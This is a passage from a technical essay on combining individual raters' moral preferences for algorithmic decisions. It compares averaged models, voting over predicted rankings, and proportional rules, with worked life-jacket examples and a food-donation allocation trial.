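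The five life jacket raters are an example of a divided group. Suppose raters 1 to 3 give a weight of 1 to each decade of youth and ignore the gain in survival chance, while raters 4 and 5 give a weight of 1 to each 10 percentage points of gain and ignore youth. The average weights are then 0.6 for youth and 0.4 for the gain. A is 25 years younger than B, which is worth 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 points, and B's gain is 30 percentage points larger, which is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points. The averaged model therefore gives the jacket to A, and the theorem guarantees that plurality and the Borda count also choose A when they use the model's rankings. With the raters' own rankings, plurality picks A and the Borda count picks B, so averaging hides the disagreement between the rules without resolving it.

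Fioravanti and colleagues give a profile in which plurality and the Borda count agree with each other but not with the head-to-head majorities. With eleven raters it looks like this:

| Ranking | Raters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 |
| B, C, A | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 |

A beats both B and C head to head, by six votes to five each time. But B has the most first places, with five, and wins the Borda count with 14 points to A's 12. No single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model can generate this profile, because the theorem implies that the rules would agree under any such model.

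Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters as a mixture of several models, which could represent distinct groups, though they acknowledge that their theory would not apply to such a mixture. They also found that averaging rarely changed the winner on the Moral Machine data, but that finding does not carry over to a more deeply divided group.

### Two raters at +1 and one at −5

A single feature is enough to show how averaging can override a majority. Suppose three raters have weights of +1, +1 and −5 for youth. The first two lean towards the younger person and the third strongly favours the older. The average weight is

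(1 + 1 − 5) / 3 = −1

so the averaged model saves the older person every time, although two of the three raters would more often save the younger one. The next table compares the averaged model with the raters' own choices, using the Thurstone-Mosteller formula:

| Age gap in decades | Majority of the raters' likeliest choices | Younger person's share of the raters' choices | Averaged model's probability for the younger person |
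|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | younger, 2 to 1 | 46% | 31% |
| 1 | younger, 2 to 1 | 56% | 16% |
| 2 | younger, 2 to 1 | 65% | 2% |

With a gap of five years, the first two raters are so unsure that the third can tip the overall share of choices towards the older person. As the gap widens, the first two become surer and the younger person's share rises. The averaged model instead gives a higher probability to the older person, whom only the third rater favours. A model fitted to the pooled choices between people ten or more years apart would favour the younger person.

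One might defend this result on the grounds that the third rater cares five times as much. If that were true, some theories of fairness would let that rater prevail. But the weights don't show how much anyone cares. Let w be a rater's true weights and s the standard deviation of the noise when that rater compares two people. Then

P(x over z) = Φ(w·(x − z) / s)

The answers determine only the ratio w/s. Noothigattu and colleagues fix the noise at the same level for every voter, so each fitted β is this ratio. A fitted β of −5 may come from someone with w = −5 and s = 1, or from someone with w = −1 and s = 0.2, who cares no more than the other two but answers five times as consistently. Both would give the same answers with the same probabilities. Halpern and colleagues' formula has the same ambiguity because it multiplies the rater's values by a single factor for consistency.

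Averaging the raters' weights gives consistent raters more influence. This would make sense if everyone were estimating the same correct answer, since steadier judges would then be more reliable. In moral disputes, though, consistency may come from a crude rule. Someone who always saves the older person, regardless of anything else, will have a very large weight on age, while someone who struggles with each case and sees reasons on both sides will have small weights and hardly affect the average.

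The life jacket example is just as sensitive. If raters 4 and 5 keep their priorities but answer twice as consistently, their weight for the gain rises from 1 to 2. They become more likely to rank B above C (98% instead of 84%), but their most likely ranking is still B, C, A. The average weight for the gain rises to 0.8, so B's advantage on that feature is now worth 2.4 points against A's 1.5, and the jacket goes to B.

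In the Moral Machine data, most voters' fitted weights and their influence on the average also depend on when the software stopped searching.

### Putting the weights on one scale

One remedy is to rescale every rater's weights to the same length before averaging. With one feature, this turns the weights +1, +1 and −5 into +1, +1 and −1, so the average favours the majority instead of the rater with the largest weight. However, in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse averaging with vectors of length 1 and find that a minority wins less than its share of disputes.

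When there are several features, the result of rescaling depends on their units. Suppose one rater has weights of 0.6 per decade of youth and 0.8 per ten points of survival chance, and another has 1 and 0. Both vectors have length 1, and the second rater's weight for youth is 1.7 times the first rater's. If the researcher measures youth in years instead, the weights become (0.06, 0.8) and (0.1, 0). After both vectors are rescaled to length 1, the second rater's weight for youth is 13 times the first rater's, though nobody's priorities have changed. Researchers can reduce this arbitrariness by dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the survey, but the weights then depend on which scenarios they wrote.

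Rescaling also gives a rater who answered at random the same influence as everyone else, and it removes any real differences in how much people care. To preserve those differences, researchers would need evidence beyond the choices. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as a possible source, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people take longer to decide when they find the options close.

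Another option is to use many sets of weights instead of one. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, criticises the earlier kidney study, on which she was lead author, for assuming that one set of scores could represent raters who disagreed widely. Her new method uses the same survey answers to estimate how the weights for age, drinking and cancer vary across people. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that pair's donor.

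Freedman simulated 50 runs of five years and measured the recipients' average rank under the drawn weights, from 1 for the best of the eight profiles to 8 for the worst. The median was 3.24 with the new method, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with equal weights for everyone. All three matched about 62% of patients. The measure favours the new method because the ranks come from the same drawn weights that the method used to choose the matches. The random draws give minority views some influence, but they also make a patient's priority depend partly on luck.

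## Letting the predicted raters vote

Researchers can keep a separate model of each rater instead of averaging the models. When a decision comes up, each model predicts how its rater would rank the alternatives, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this approach *virtual democracy*, because the models stand in for voters when there is no time to consult them.

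Suppose each of three raters has a model with two weights, one for every decade a passenger is under 70 and one for every ten percentage points the jacket adds to the passenger's chance of survival. Passenger P is 20 and would gain 10 points, Q is 40 and would gain 30, and R is 60 and would gain 50.

| Model | Weights (youth, gain) | Values of P, Q, R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1 | P, Q, R |
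| Rater 2 | 2, 1 | 11, 9, 7 | P, Q, R |
| Rater 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 15, 25 | R, Q, P |
| Average of the three | 1, 2 | 7, 9, 11 | R, Q, P |

Two of the three predicted raters put P first, so P wins under plurality. P also wins the Borda count, with 4 points against 3 for Q and 2 for R. The averaged model ranks P last because rater 3's large weight for the gain dominates the average.

In a vote, only the order of each rater's predicted values matters. Doubling all of rater 3's weights would leave that rater's ranking unchanged, so raters no longer gain influence by answering more consistently. But a strong preference counts no more than a weak one, and a model fitted to careless answers gets a full vote.

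Voting also takes more computation, but Kahng and colleagues note that a small group that isn't in a hurry can use all its models for every decision. The choice of voting rule matters again, because the theorem that the rules agree applies only to rankings from a single averaged model.

### Head-to-head majorities

Many voting rules compare the alternatives two at a time. One alternative beats another if more than half of the raters rank it higher. *Copeland's method* gives each alternative a point for every alternative it beats. For the eleven raters in the previous section, A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so A wins, although B wins under both plurality and the Borda count. An alternative that beats all the others, as A does here, is a *Condorcet winner*.

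Some groups have no Condorcet winner. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which 52 of 100 people prefer A to B, 64 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, called a *majority cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Copeland's method gives each alternative one point, so it can't separate them. The Borda count ranks B first, because B wins 48 + 64 = 112 individual comparisons, while A wins 97 and C wins 91.

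Other rules break the cycle by overruling one of the majorities. The *Kemeny rule* picks the ranking that matches the most individual comparisons by the raters. Here that ranking is B, C, A, which matches 64 + 55 + 48 = 167 of the 300 comparisons. It overrules only the narrowest majority, the 52 people who prefer A to B.

Copeland's method and the Kemeny rule are *pairwise-majority consistent*. If the majority preferences between pairs of alternatives form a complete ranking, without ties or cycles, these rules return that ranking. The Borda count doesn't have this property.

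### How other alternatives affect the winner

Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which the Borda winner depends on who else is in the running. Half of the raters rank five alternatives x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. One rater from each half gives these points:

| | x | u | v | y | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second ranking | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
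| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The winner is x. If u and v drop out, the rankings become x, y, w and y, w, x. Now y has 3 points, x has 2 and w has 1, so y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. In the first ranking, u and v stood between x and y, so x led y by three points. Without them x leads by one point, while y still leads x by two in the second ranking.

Copeland's method makes the same switch. With all five alternatives, x beats u and v but ties with y and w, so it loses both of its points when u and v are removed. This can happen only because no alternative beats all the others. A Condorcet winner stays first under Copeland's method whichever other alternatives are removed, since each comparison involves only two alternatives, but under the Borda count such removals can displace it.

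This is a practical problem for a system that makes decisions every day. If a charity uses the Borda count to decide which food pantry gets a delivery, the ranking of two pantries can change when a third one closes. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that choices may become "glaringly inconsistent" when the set of alternatives keeps changing.

### Which rules withstand prediction errors

Predicted rankings contain mistakes, so Kahng and colleagues chose between voting rules by how likely each was to give the same result on the predictions as on the raters' true rankings. They call a rule robust if, when it places one alternative clearly above another using the true rankings, it is unlikely to reverse them using the predicted ones.

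They describe the mistakes with the *Mallows model*:

P(predicted ranking) = φ^d / Z

Here d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0 the predictions are almost always perfect, and at 1 every ranking is equally likely. If a rater's true ranking is A, B, C and φ is 0.5, the probabilities are:

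| Predicted ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38% |
| B, A, C or A, C, B | 1 | 19% each |
| B, C, A or C, A, B | 2 | 10% each |
| C, B, A | 3 | 5% |

Researchers normally use this model for voters who are all trying to identify one correct ranking. Kahng and colleagues instead assume that each rater has their own true ranking, and they attribute the errors to the learning algorithm.

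To set φ, Kahng and colleagues start from the share of pairs that a rater's model predicts correctly, which they put at about 90% in their own project. If this were the accuracy for neighbours in the ranking, φ would be 1/9, and the model would almost never misorder alternatives 30 places apart. They consider this too optimistic and assume instead that the 90% applies to comparisons between the rater's first choice and the alternative in position κ. With κ = 10, their formula gives a φ of about 0.71, and the model orders neighbours correctly only 58% of the time.

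Their main theorem concerns the average Borda score, meaning the points per rater. Suppose the models' accuracy is above 50%, and choose any small ε. There is then a constant T such that, if x's true average score exceeds y's by at least 2s, and s is at least T × κ log κ,

P(the predicted Borda count puts x above y) ≥ 1 − ε^n

where n is the number of raters. With a wide enough gap, the chance of a reversal falls exponentially as the number of raters grows. The proof has three steps.

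1. The probability that one prediction moves an alternative down by s or more places is at most φ^s / (1 − φ), so large displacements are rare.
2. For x's average score to fall by s, the displacements of all n raters must add up to at least ns. The errors are independent, so the probability of any combination of displacements is at most the product of the raters' separate bounds. Even after adding up all the combinations, the total shrinks exponentially with n once s is large enough.
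3. The same bound covers a rise of s in y's average score. If neither change happens, x stays ahead.

Swapping two neighbours in one rater's ranking changes the score that rater gives each of them by only one point, so small mistakes should seldom overturn a wide gap. But Kahng and colleagues' bound is useful only when the gap is very wide, about 13 points with 100 raters and φ = 0.5. Three life jacket passengers can differ by at most 2 points, so for them only a comparison with real group choices can show how well the Borda count handles errors.

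The second theorem shows that a large enough group can have true rankings with clear majorities that every pairwise-majority consistent rule will probably get wrong. This holds for any φ between 0 and 1 and any set of three or more alternatives.

Their construction is easiest to follow with ten alternatives and φ = 0.5. Suppose 60% of the raters rank x first, y second and then the other eight. The remaining 40% rank y first, the other eight in the same order, and x last. Every head-to-head comparison has a clear majority, and x beats everyone by 60 to 40. In the first group x and y are neighbours, so the models reverse them one time in three. In the second group they are at opposite ends, and the models reverse them less than 1% of the time. The predicted share for x over y is therefore

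0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0.008 ≈ 0.40

The 60% majority for x has become a 60% majority for y, and adding raters only makes the wrong result more certain. By the same calculation, even a true majority of 74% would flip. A head-to-head comparison counts every rater equally, whether x and y are adjacent or at opposite ends of the ranking, though mistakes are most common when they are adjacent.

Plurality, which neither theorem covers, also fails here. The share of raters whose predicted first choice is x falls from 60% to 30%, while y's share falls only from 40% to 35%.

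The Borda count avoids the mistake only because it already ranks y above x on the true rankings. There, y averages 8.4 points and x averages 5.4, although 60% of the raters rank x first. Kahng and colleagues judge each rule by its own result on the true rankings, so their theorems don't show which result is morally better. Someone who thinks a 60% majority should prevail will reject the Borda winner even when the predictions are perfect. The negative theorem also concerns a worst case and doesn't establish how often real groups have rankings like these.

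Kahng and colleagues then tested the Borda count in simulations with 100 raters and 40 alternatives. They drew each rater's true ranking from around a common order or its reverse, added Mallows noise with dispersion φ, and counted how often pairs of alternatives swapped places. When all the raters leaned the same way, no pairs swapped for φ up to 0.3. At φ = 0.9, pairs with nearly equal scores swapped almost half the time. In every simulation, swaps became rarer as the gap between the true scores widened.

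Close results were harder to predict when the group was divided. At φ = 0.4, the error rate for pairs less than a point apart was below 1% when all the raters leaned the same way, but about 40% when they were evenly split between opposite orders. Opposing rankings cancel out and leave most scores close together, so the Borda count is least reliable for groups that disagree most. The simulations tested no other voting rule, so they can't show how much better the Borda count is than other rules in typical cases.

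### When the models share their mistakes

The proof for the Borda count multiplies the raters' error probabilities, which is valid only if the models' errors are independent of one another. It also assumes that φ is the same for every rater and that errors scatter around each true ranking without favouring any particular kind of alternative.

Real models can easily violate these assumptions and make errors that adding raters doesn't remove. If a survey doesn't record whether a passenger is pregnant, each rater's model will underrate pregnant passengers the rater would have saved. Hierarchical models, which fill gaps in a rater's answers with the group's average, pull all dissenters in the same direction.

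Suppose x truly leads y by an average of 2 points, and the predicted lead for a single rater is typically off by 5 points. If the errors of 100 models are independent, the average is typically off by only 0.5 points, and x loses its lead about once in 30,000 cases. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the typical error of the average is

5 × √(0.8/100 + 0.2) ≈ 2.3 points

and x loses its lead 19% of the time. With 1,000 raters, the figure is still 19%.

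*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), a larger study, used predictions of real people's votes instead of simulated noise. More than 50,000 AI "voting personas" estimated how people who abstained would have voted in 363 scenarios from participatory budgeting and national elections. Inaccurate estimates did not significantly affect the consistency of results under the voting methods the paper calls fair. This supports Kahng and colleagues' general point that some voting rules tolerate errors better than others, but it does not test their theorem about the Borda count.

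### Sharing out donated food

The fullest practical trial of virtual democracy concerned food donations in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers with surplus food call the nonprofit 412 Food Rescue. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer delivers it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, often because dispatchers chose whatever was convenient. A dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would lighten this work and distribute the food more fairly, though fairer distribution could mean longer drives for volunteers.

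The researchers built 23 individual models. Three represented all the employees who oversaw the matching, eight represented recipient organisations, six represented volunteers and six represented donors. One volunteer model represented a couple who took part together. Apart from the employees, the participants had responded to an email from the charity, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food had no models of their own, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the charity worked, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them.

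Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. In a second session, participants could write their own scoring rules. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the models learned from their choices. After the 15 people who completed all the sessions saw both their learned model and their own rules, ten chose the model to represent them and five chose their rules.

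Lee and colleagues tested both versions on 50 new pairs for 14 of these people. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of the answers and the written rules predicted 78%. The learned models' scores ranged from 56% to 94%, and the volunteer whose model scored 56% had written rules that scored 80%. Using the better version for each person raises the average to 86%, still below the 90% that Kahng and colleagues give for the project.

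Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations, but each learned model gave size a single weight, so its scores could only rise or fall steadily with size. Adding squared terms captured these preferences better but slightly lowered overall accuracy, probably because there were too few answers to estimate the extra weights. The final models kept the single weight, so they would tend to underrate the same medium-sized organisations for all of these participants.

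When a donation arrived, every model ranked all the organisations that could take it, and the Borda count combined the rankings. The votes were not equal. All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and the researchers used the average of the weights they proposed:

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
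| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One employee therefore had about five times as much influence as one recipient organisation. Unequal votes also make averaging less effective at reducing prediction errors, because a mistake in an employee's model counts for much more. If the errors are independent, these 23 weighted votes reduce them only about as well as 12 equal votes would.

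The dispatcher would see the twelve organisations with the highest Borda scores, along with each group's average ranking of them, and make the final choice. The system took about five seconds per donation.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = all organisations get the same number) | 68 | 42 |
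| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, without making drives longer. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, which is probably close to the lowest possible given opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepts.

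Lee and colleagues didn't compare the vote with an averaged model or a simple formula, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from voting. The features included the time since an organisation's last donation and its recent donation total, and any algorithm that gave these enough weight would have spread the food more evenly. Also, every chosen organisation in the simulation accepted its donation, which a dispatcher can't count on.

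The trial also didn't establish whether the participants, as a group, would have made the same choices. Everyone answered the same 50 test pairs, so researchers could partly check this by comparing the real majority on each pair with the majority the models predict. Lee and colleagues report only how well each model predicted its own rater.

The voting system doesn't appear to have gone into routine use. Kahng and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were using the Borda count in their "implemented" system, and the researchers had built the interface into the charity's software. But Lee and colleagues describe field deployment as their next step. Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers on the project, still relied on the results from historical data when he presented the system in a Harvard lecture.

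The tool that went into use was simpler. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes "Suggested Nonprofits", a feature of the software that 412 Food Rescue uses, and traces it to research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*. The feature removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up the list those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. The description mentions no individual models and no voting. The feature leaves out local food insecurity, which the original research had identified as important, because the data are incomplete in some of the areas the software covers.

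Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that organisations in the lowest quarter for donations have received twice as many since the feature launched. Some of them would probably have received more anyway, since an unusually poor period tends to be followed by a better one. Even so, dispatchers now use a ranking based on two of the features that participants considered important, and not on anyone's predicted votes.

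## Finding out whom the combined result overrides

An averaged model or a vote gives the group one answer, but that answer doesn't show how strongly the raters on the losing side object. Suppose 100 raters each say whether A or B should get the jacket, and they split evenly. If all 100 are indifferent, either choice suits everyone, but if they all feel strongly, any choice overrides half the group.

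*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three populations that could produce this result. It assumes that a rater with no preference, when forced to choose, is equally likely to pick either option.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | nobody |
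| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | never | nobody |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | everybody |

A survey that collects one forced choice per rater can only measure how often different raters disagree, so it can't tell the three populations apart, no matter how many people take part. A lopsided result is ambiguous too. If A wins 70–30, every rater may choose A 70% of the time, or 70% of the raters may always choose A.

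Asking the same raters twice measures how much of the disagreement is settled:

settled disagreement = 2 × (how often different raters disagree − how often a rater contradicts their own earlier answer)

This is 0 if all raters lean the same way to the same degree, and 1 if they form two firm halves. If raters in a 50–50 scenario contradict themselves 20% of the time, it is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. With 24 raters, the size of a Life Jacket group, that figure has a standard error of about 0.16, which is small enough to tell firm camps from general wavering but not much more. The formula also assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so raters who remember their first answer and stick to it will look firmer than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated answers, where it needed both repeated questions and a "no preference" option to recognise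 all three populations.

### Two answers from the same rater

Asking about more scenarios doesn't show whom the combined result overrides if each rater answers only one. Suppose half of a population always wants to save the younger person and half the older. In another population, half want the life jacket to go where it adds most to the chance of survival and half where it adds least. Every question splits both populations 50–50. But if two passengers differed only in age, the first population would be bitterly divided and the second would be indifferent.

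The difference matters to anyone who wants to avoid unequal outcomes. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the group and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, so a rule based only on averages ranks the options equally. A rule that subtracts half the standard deviation from the average gives them scores of 2 and 1.5, but researchers have to know how widely the raters' values spread to apply it.

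Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that one comparison per rater reveals the group's average weights but not their spread, while two reveal the entire distribution. Their model uses a weighted sum of features, with each rater's weights scaled to a vector θ of length 1. Researchers can ask about any mixture of feature differences, and they put each question to a new random rater.

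Let q be the difference between the two passengers in a question, also scaled to length 1. A rater picks the first passenger when θ·q is positive. If we average the vectors q over all the questions in which this rater would pick the first passenger, the parts pointing sideways from θ cancel out, and what remains points along θ. The same average taken over many raters, each answering one random question, therefore gives

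average weights = (1/c) × average of [q if the rater picks the first passenger, otherwise 0]

where c is a known constant that depends only on the number of features (1/π for two features, 5/32 for seven).

To find the spread, researchers need the average of products such as (weight for youth) × (weight for youth), or (weight for youth) × (weight for gain). They can estimate these from two answers by the same rater, using the product of the two vectors q in place of the product of two weights. In the population split over age, a rater who saves the younger person once will do so again, so the raters' opposing preferences show up in the products even though they cancel out of the average weight.

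Two answers per rater also reveal everything else about the distribution, because the averages of all products of the weights together determine it. Ge and colleagues show that one answer per rater already determines the average of every product with an odd number of weights, such as a cube. Any product with an even number of weights can be split into two products with an odd number each, so two answers from the same rater determine its average as well.

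The number of raters needed to estimate either the average or the spread grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and to the inverse square of the permitted error. By the formula above, a study with seven features needs about 2,000 raters to bring the typical error in the average weights down to 0.1. By the corresponding formula for the products of two weights, it needs about 42,000. Both numbers would be much lower if each rater answered twenty questions, because every pair of answers from one person helps.

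In principle, two answers per rater are enough to learn more than the spread, but this may take too many raters to be practical. For products of three weights and seven features, the main factor in Ge and colleagues' upper limit on the number of raters needed is about 26 billion with two answers per rater and about 36,000 with three. Both limits also include unspecified constants, and the real numbers may be much lower, but asking each rater a third question is clearly easier than recruiting the extra raters.

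Researchers can avoid the second comparison by asking each rater only whether they prefer A by more than some fixed margin. For almost any margin, one such answer per rater is enough to identify the whole distribution. Half of the divided population would report a strong preference, but nobody in the indifferent population would. Ge and colleagues do not yet have a sample size for this method, and it requires researchers to control the size of the difference between the alternatives as well as its direction.

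This result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that every vector has length 1, which means that no rater cares more than another. Another is that the options can differ in every possible mixture of features. Real options can't, because gender has two values in the survey and the number of dependents is a whole number. Halpern and colleagues explain that without such assumptions, even the average can be impossible to learn when answers are noisy. Suppose three-quarters of the raters choose A 65% of the time and the rest choose A 5% of the time. The overall result is 50–50. In a Bradley-Terry model, the first group values A more than B by 0.62 and the second values B more than A by 2.94, so the average favours B by 0.27. If every rater were indifferent, the overall result would also be 50–50, but the average would be zero.

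### A pick from three

Researchers can also learn about camps without linking each rater's answers, by letting raters pick a favourite from three alternatives. Suppose A, B and C tie 50–50 in every pair, which can happen with or without camps. If raters' values for the three are unrelated, each is the favourite of a third of the group. But if the people who like A also like B, then A and B split their supporters, and C is the favourite of nearly half.

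Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove this for a random utility model in which the alternatives' values have a joint normal distribution. A correlation between two alternatives shows whether they please the same people. Infinitely many sets of averages and correlations fit any given results for pairs, but only one also fits the picks from three, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. The proof uses the identity

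P(A, then B, then C) = P(B over C) − P(B is best of the three)

which holds because B beats C either when A is above B or when B is on top. Pairs and picks together therefore give the probability of every ranking of the three, and from those Cherapanamjeri and colleagues work out the correlations.

Their method also requires every possible order of any three alternatives to occur with probability at least γ. The number of answers it needs grows with the square of the number of alternatives, which is close to the minimum for any method. But the guarantee also includes a factor of γ⁻²⁴. If the rarest order occurs 10% of the time, that factor is 10²⁴, so the guarantee doesn't help in deciding how many raters to recruit.

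Training on picks from three alternatives instead of pairs brought only small gains on real data. The task was to predict a person's choice between two alternatives from their ranking of four others. In one simulation, all the alternatives were equally popular on average, and only the correlations carried information. A model trained on picks from three was right 79% of the time, and models trained on pairs were right 50% of the time. On real sushi rankings, the figures were 68% for picks from three and 65% for pairs, and an ordinary model without correlations reached 66%. Some kinds of sushi are more popular than others, and a model can learn that from pairs.

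Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. For the best two items, the ordinary model selected two kinds of tuna, which appeal to mostly the same people. The correlated model replaced one with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who care less for tuna. A committee choosing kidney policies to put before the public could use the same information to avoid offering two that satisfy the same people.

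The identity assumes that adding A doesn't change how a rater compares B with C, which is a particular concern in moral scenarios. A decoy effect would violate this assumption, and the effect would wrongly appear in the model as a correlation.

### What to record in a survey

The easiest precaution is to record who gave each answer. The first kidney study pooled everyone's answers, but Freedman could later use the same data to estimate how the raters differed. If the researchers had stored only the totals for each pair, that estimate would have been impossible.

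The Life Jacket survey also collected many answers from each rater, but nobody answered the same scenario twice. Repeating the group's shared scenario near the end would add one screen to the current 17 and show how many members had a settled view of it. The survey could also offer a "no preference" button to half the raters, because offering it to everyone would make the rankings harder to use in a vote. The button's wording would need care, as with Bigman and Gray's equal-treatment option.

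### How much a minority gets from averaging

Once researchers know that a group contains distinct camps, they can work out how often each gets its way. Feffer and colleagues did this for averaged weights. They modeled a population with a majority and a minority, where everyone within a camp has the same weights. This assumption makes it easy to see whose wishes the average follows, though they don't think real camps are so uniform.

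Each group's weights form a vector of length 1, and the angle between the two vectors measures their disagreement. If the differences between alternatives are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree on a share of cases equal to the angle divided by 180°. At 60° they disagree on a third of cases, and at 150° on five-sixths. The averaged vector lies between the two, closer to the majority's, and

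minority's share of disputed cases = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

A proportional outcome would give a minority of 20% its way in 20% of disputes. The formula gives less:

| Minority's share of the raters | Disputes won at 60° | Disputes won at 120° | Disputes won at 150° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 21% | 13% |
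| 40% | 39% | 34% | 26% |

When the groups broadly agree, the average is close to proportional. The more they disagree, the further the minority falls below its proportional share. At 180°, where the groups disagree about everything, the average follows the majority.

Voting on each case would be harsher on the minority than averaging, although the title *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* makes averaging sound worse than the alternatives. In a choice between two outcomes, a majority whose members share the same priorities wins every dispute under both plurality and the Borda count. Averaging honestly reported priorities gives the minority some influence, because it mixes the two groups' priorities before any particular case comes up.

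### When raters answer strategically

Averaging also gives raters a reason to misreport their priorities. Suppose 70% of the raters care only about youth and 30% care only about the gain in survival chance. If both groups answer honestly, the average weights are 0.7 for youth and 0.3 for the gain, and the minority wins 26% of disputes. Now the majority pretends to dislike large gains, and reports weights of 0.90 for youth and −0.43 for the gain:

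youth: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63

gain: 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 = 0

The average now gives the gain no weight, and the minority wins nothing. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report a vector of length 1 that brings the average back to exactly what the majority wants. The majority must therefore win every dispute at any *Nash equilibrium*, a point where neither group can do better by changing its answers.

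Such a point doesn't always exist. If the minority's share is α, the angle between the groups' true weights has to be less than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

which is about 155° for a minority of 30% and 125° for one of 45%. Beyond that, at least one group always has a reason to change its answers again. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that nobody has to organise this, as long as each person knows the groups' relative sizes and the direction of the average.

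Online workers paid for a single short survey are unlikely to know either, or to bother. Strategic voting is more of a risk when the raters have a stake in the result and can watch the system's decisions, as was true of the donors and recipient organisations in the food rescue project. Their system used the Borda count, but Feffer and colleagues point out that switching to it from averaging doesn't necessarily prevent strategic voting.

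### Medians and random draws

Extreme weights shift a median less than an average. The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the raters' weights on each feature and takes the middle one. For the earlier raters with weights of +1, +1 and −5 for youth, it gives +1, and would still give +1 if the third rater reported −500. Under this rule, a single rater cannot gain by misreporting, although a group acting together sometimes can. The *geometric median* is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the raters' vectors, and a single rater can sometimes gain by misreporting under it.

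In a population of two uniform groups, both medians equal the majority's weights, so the majority wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. Feffer and colleagues consider the coordinate-wise median arguably worse than averaging for this reason. The coordinate-wise median can also produce priorities that no rater holds. If one rater cares only about age, another only about health and a third only about dependents, the middle weight on every feature is zero, and the model scores all passengers equally.

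*Random dictatorship* picks one rater at random and follows that person's model. A minority of 30% then gets its way in 30% of disputes on average, and raters have no reason to lie, since their answers matter only if they are picked. Critics object that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. If a single draw permanently sets a car's ethics, the minority wins either every dispute or none. A new draw for each decision, much like Freedman's method for kidney exchange, evens this out over time but leaves each outcome to chance.

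### Taking turns over many decisions

A system that makes many decisions can be proportional without a lottery if it keeps track of whose preferences its earlier decisions followed. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) start from a group of 51% that always agrees. Under majority voting, this group determines every decision and the other 49% determine none. They look for rules that let raters who agree determine a share of the decisions roughly equal to their share of the group.

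Their simplest rule is *Sequential Phragmén*, which builds on a nineteenth-century voting method. Each rater approves one or more of the alternatives. The chosen alternative creates a load of 1, which the raters who approve it share, and the rule picks the alternative that keeps the highest resulting load among its supporters as low as possible. Suppose raters 1 to 3 always approve the youngest passenger and raters 4 and 5 always approve the one with the largest gain:

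| Decision | Load per supporter if "youngest" wins | Load per supporter if "largest gain" wins | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | youngest |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | largest gain |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | youngest |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | tie, say youngest |
| 5 | 4/3 | 1 | largest gain |

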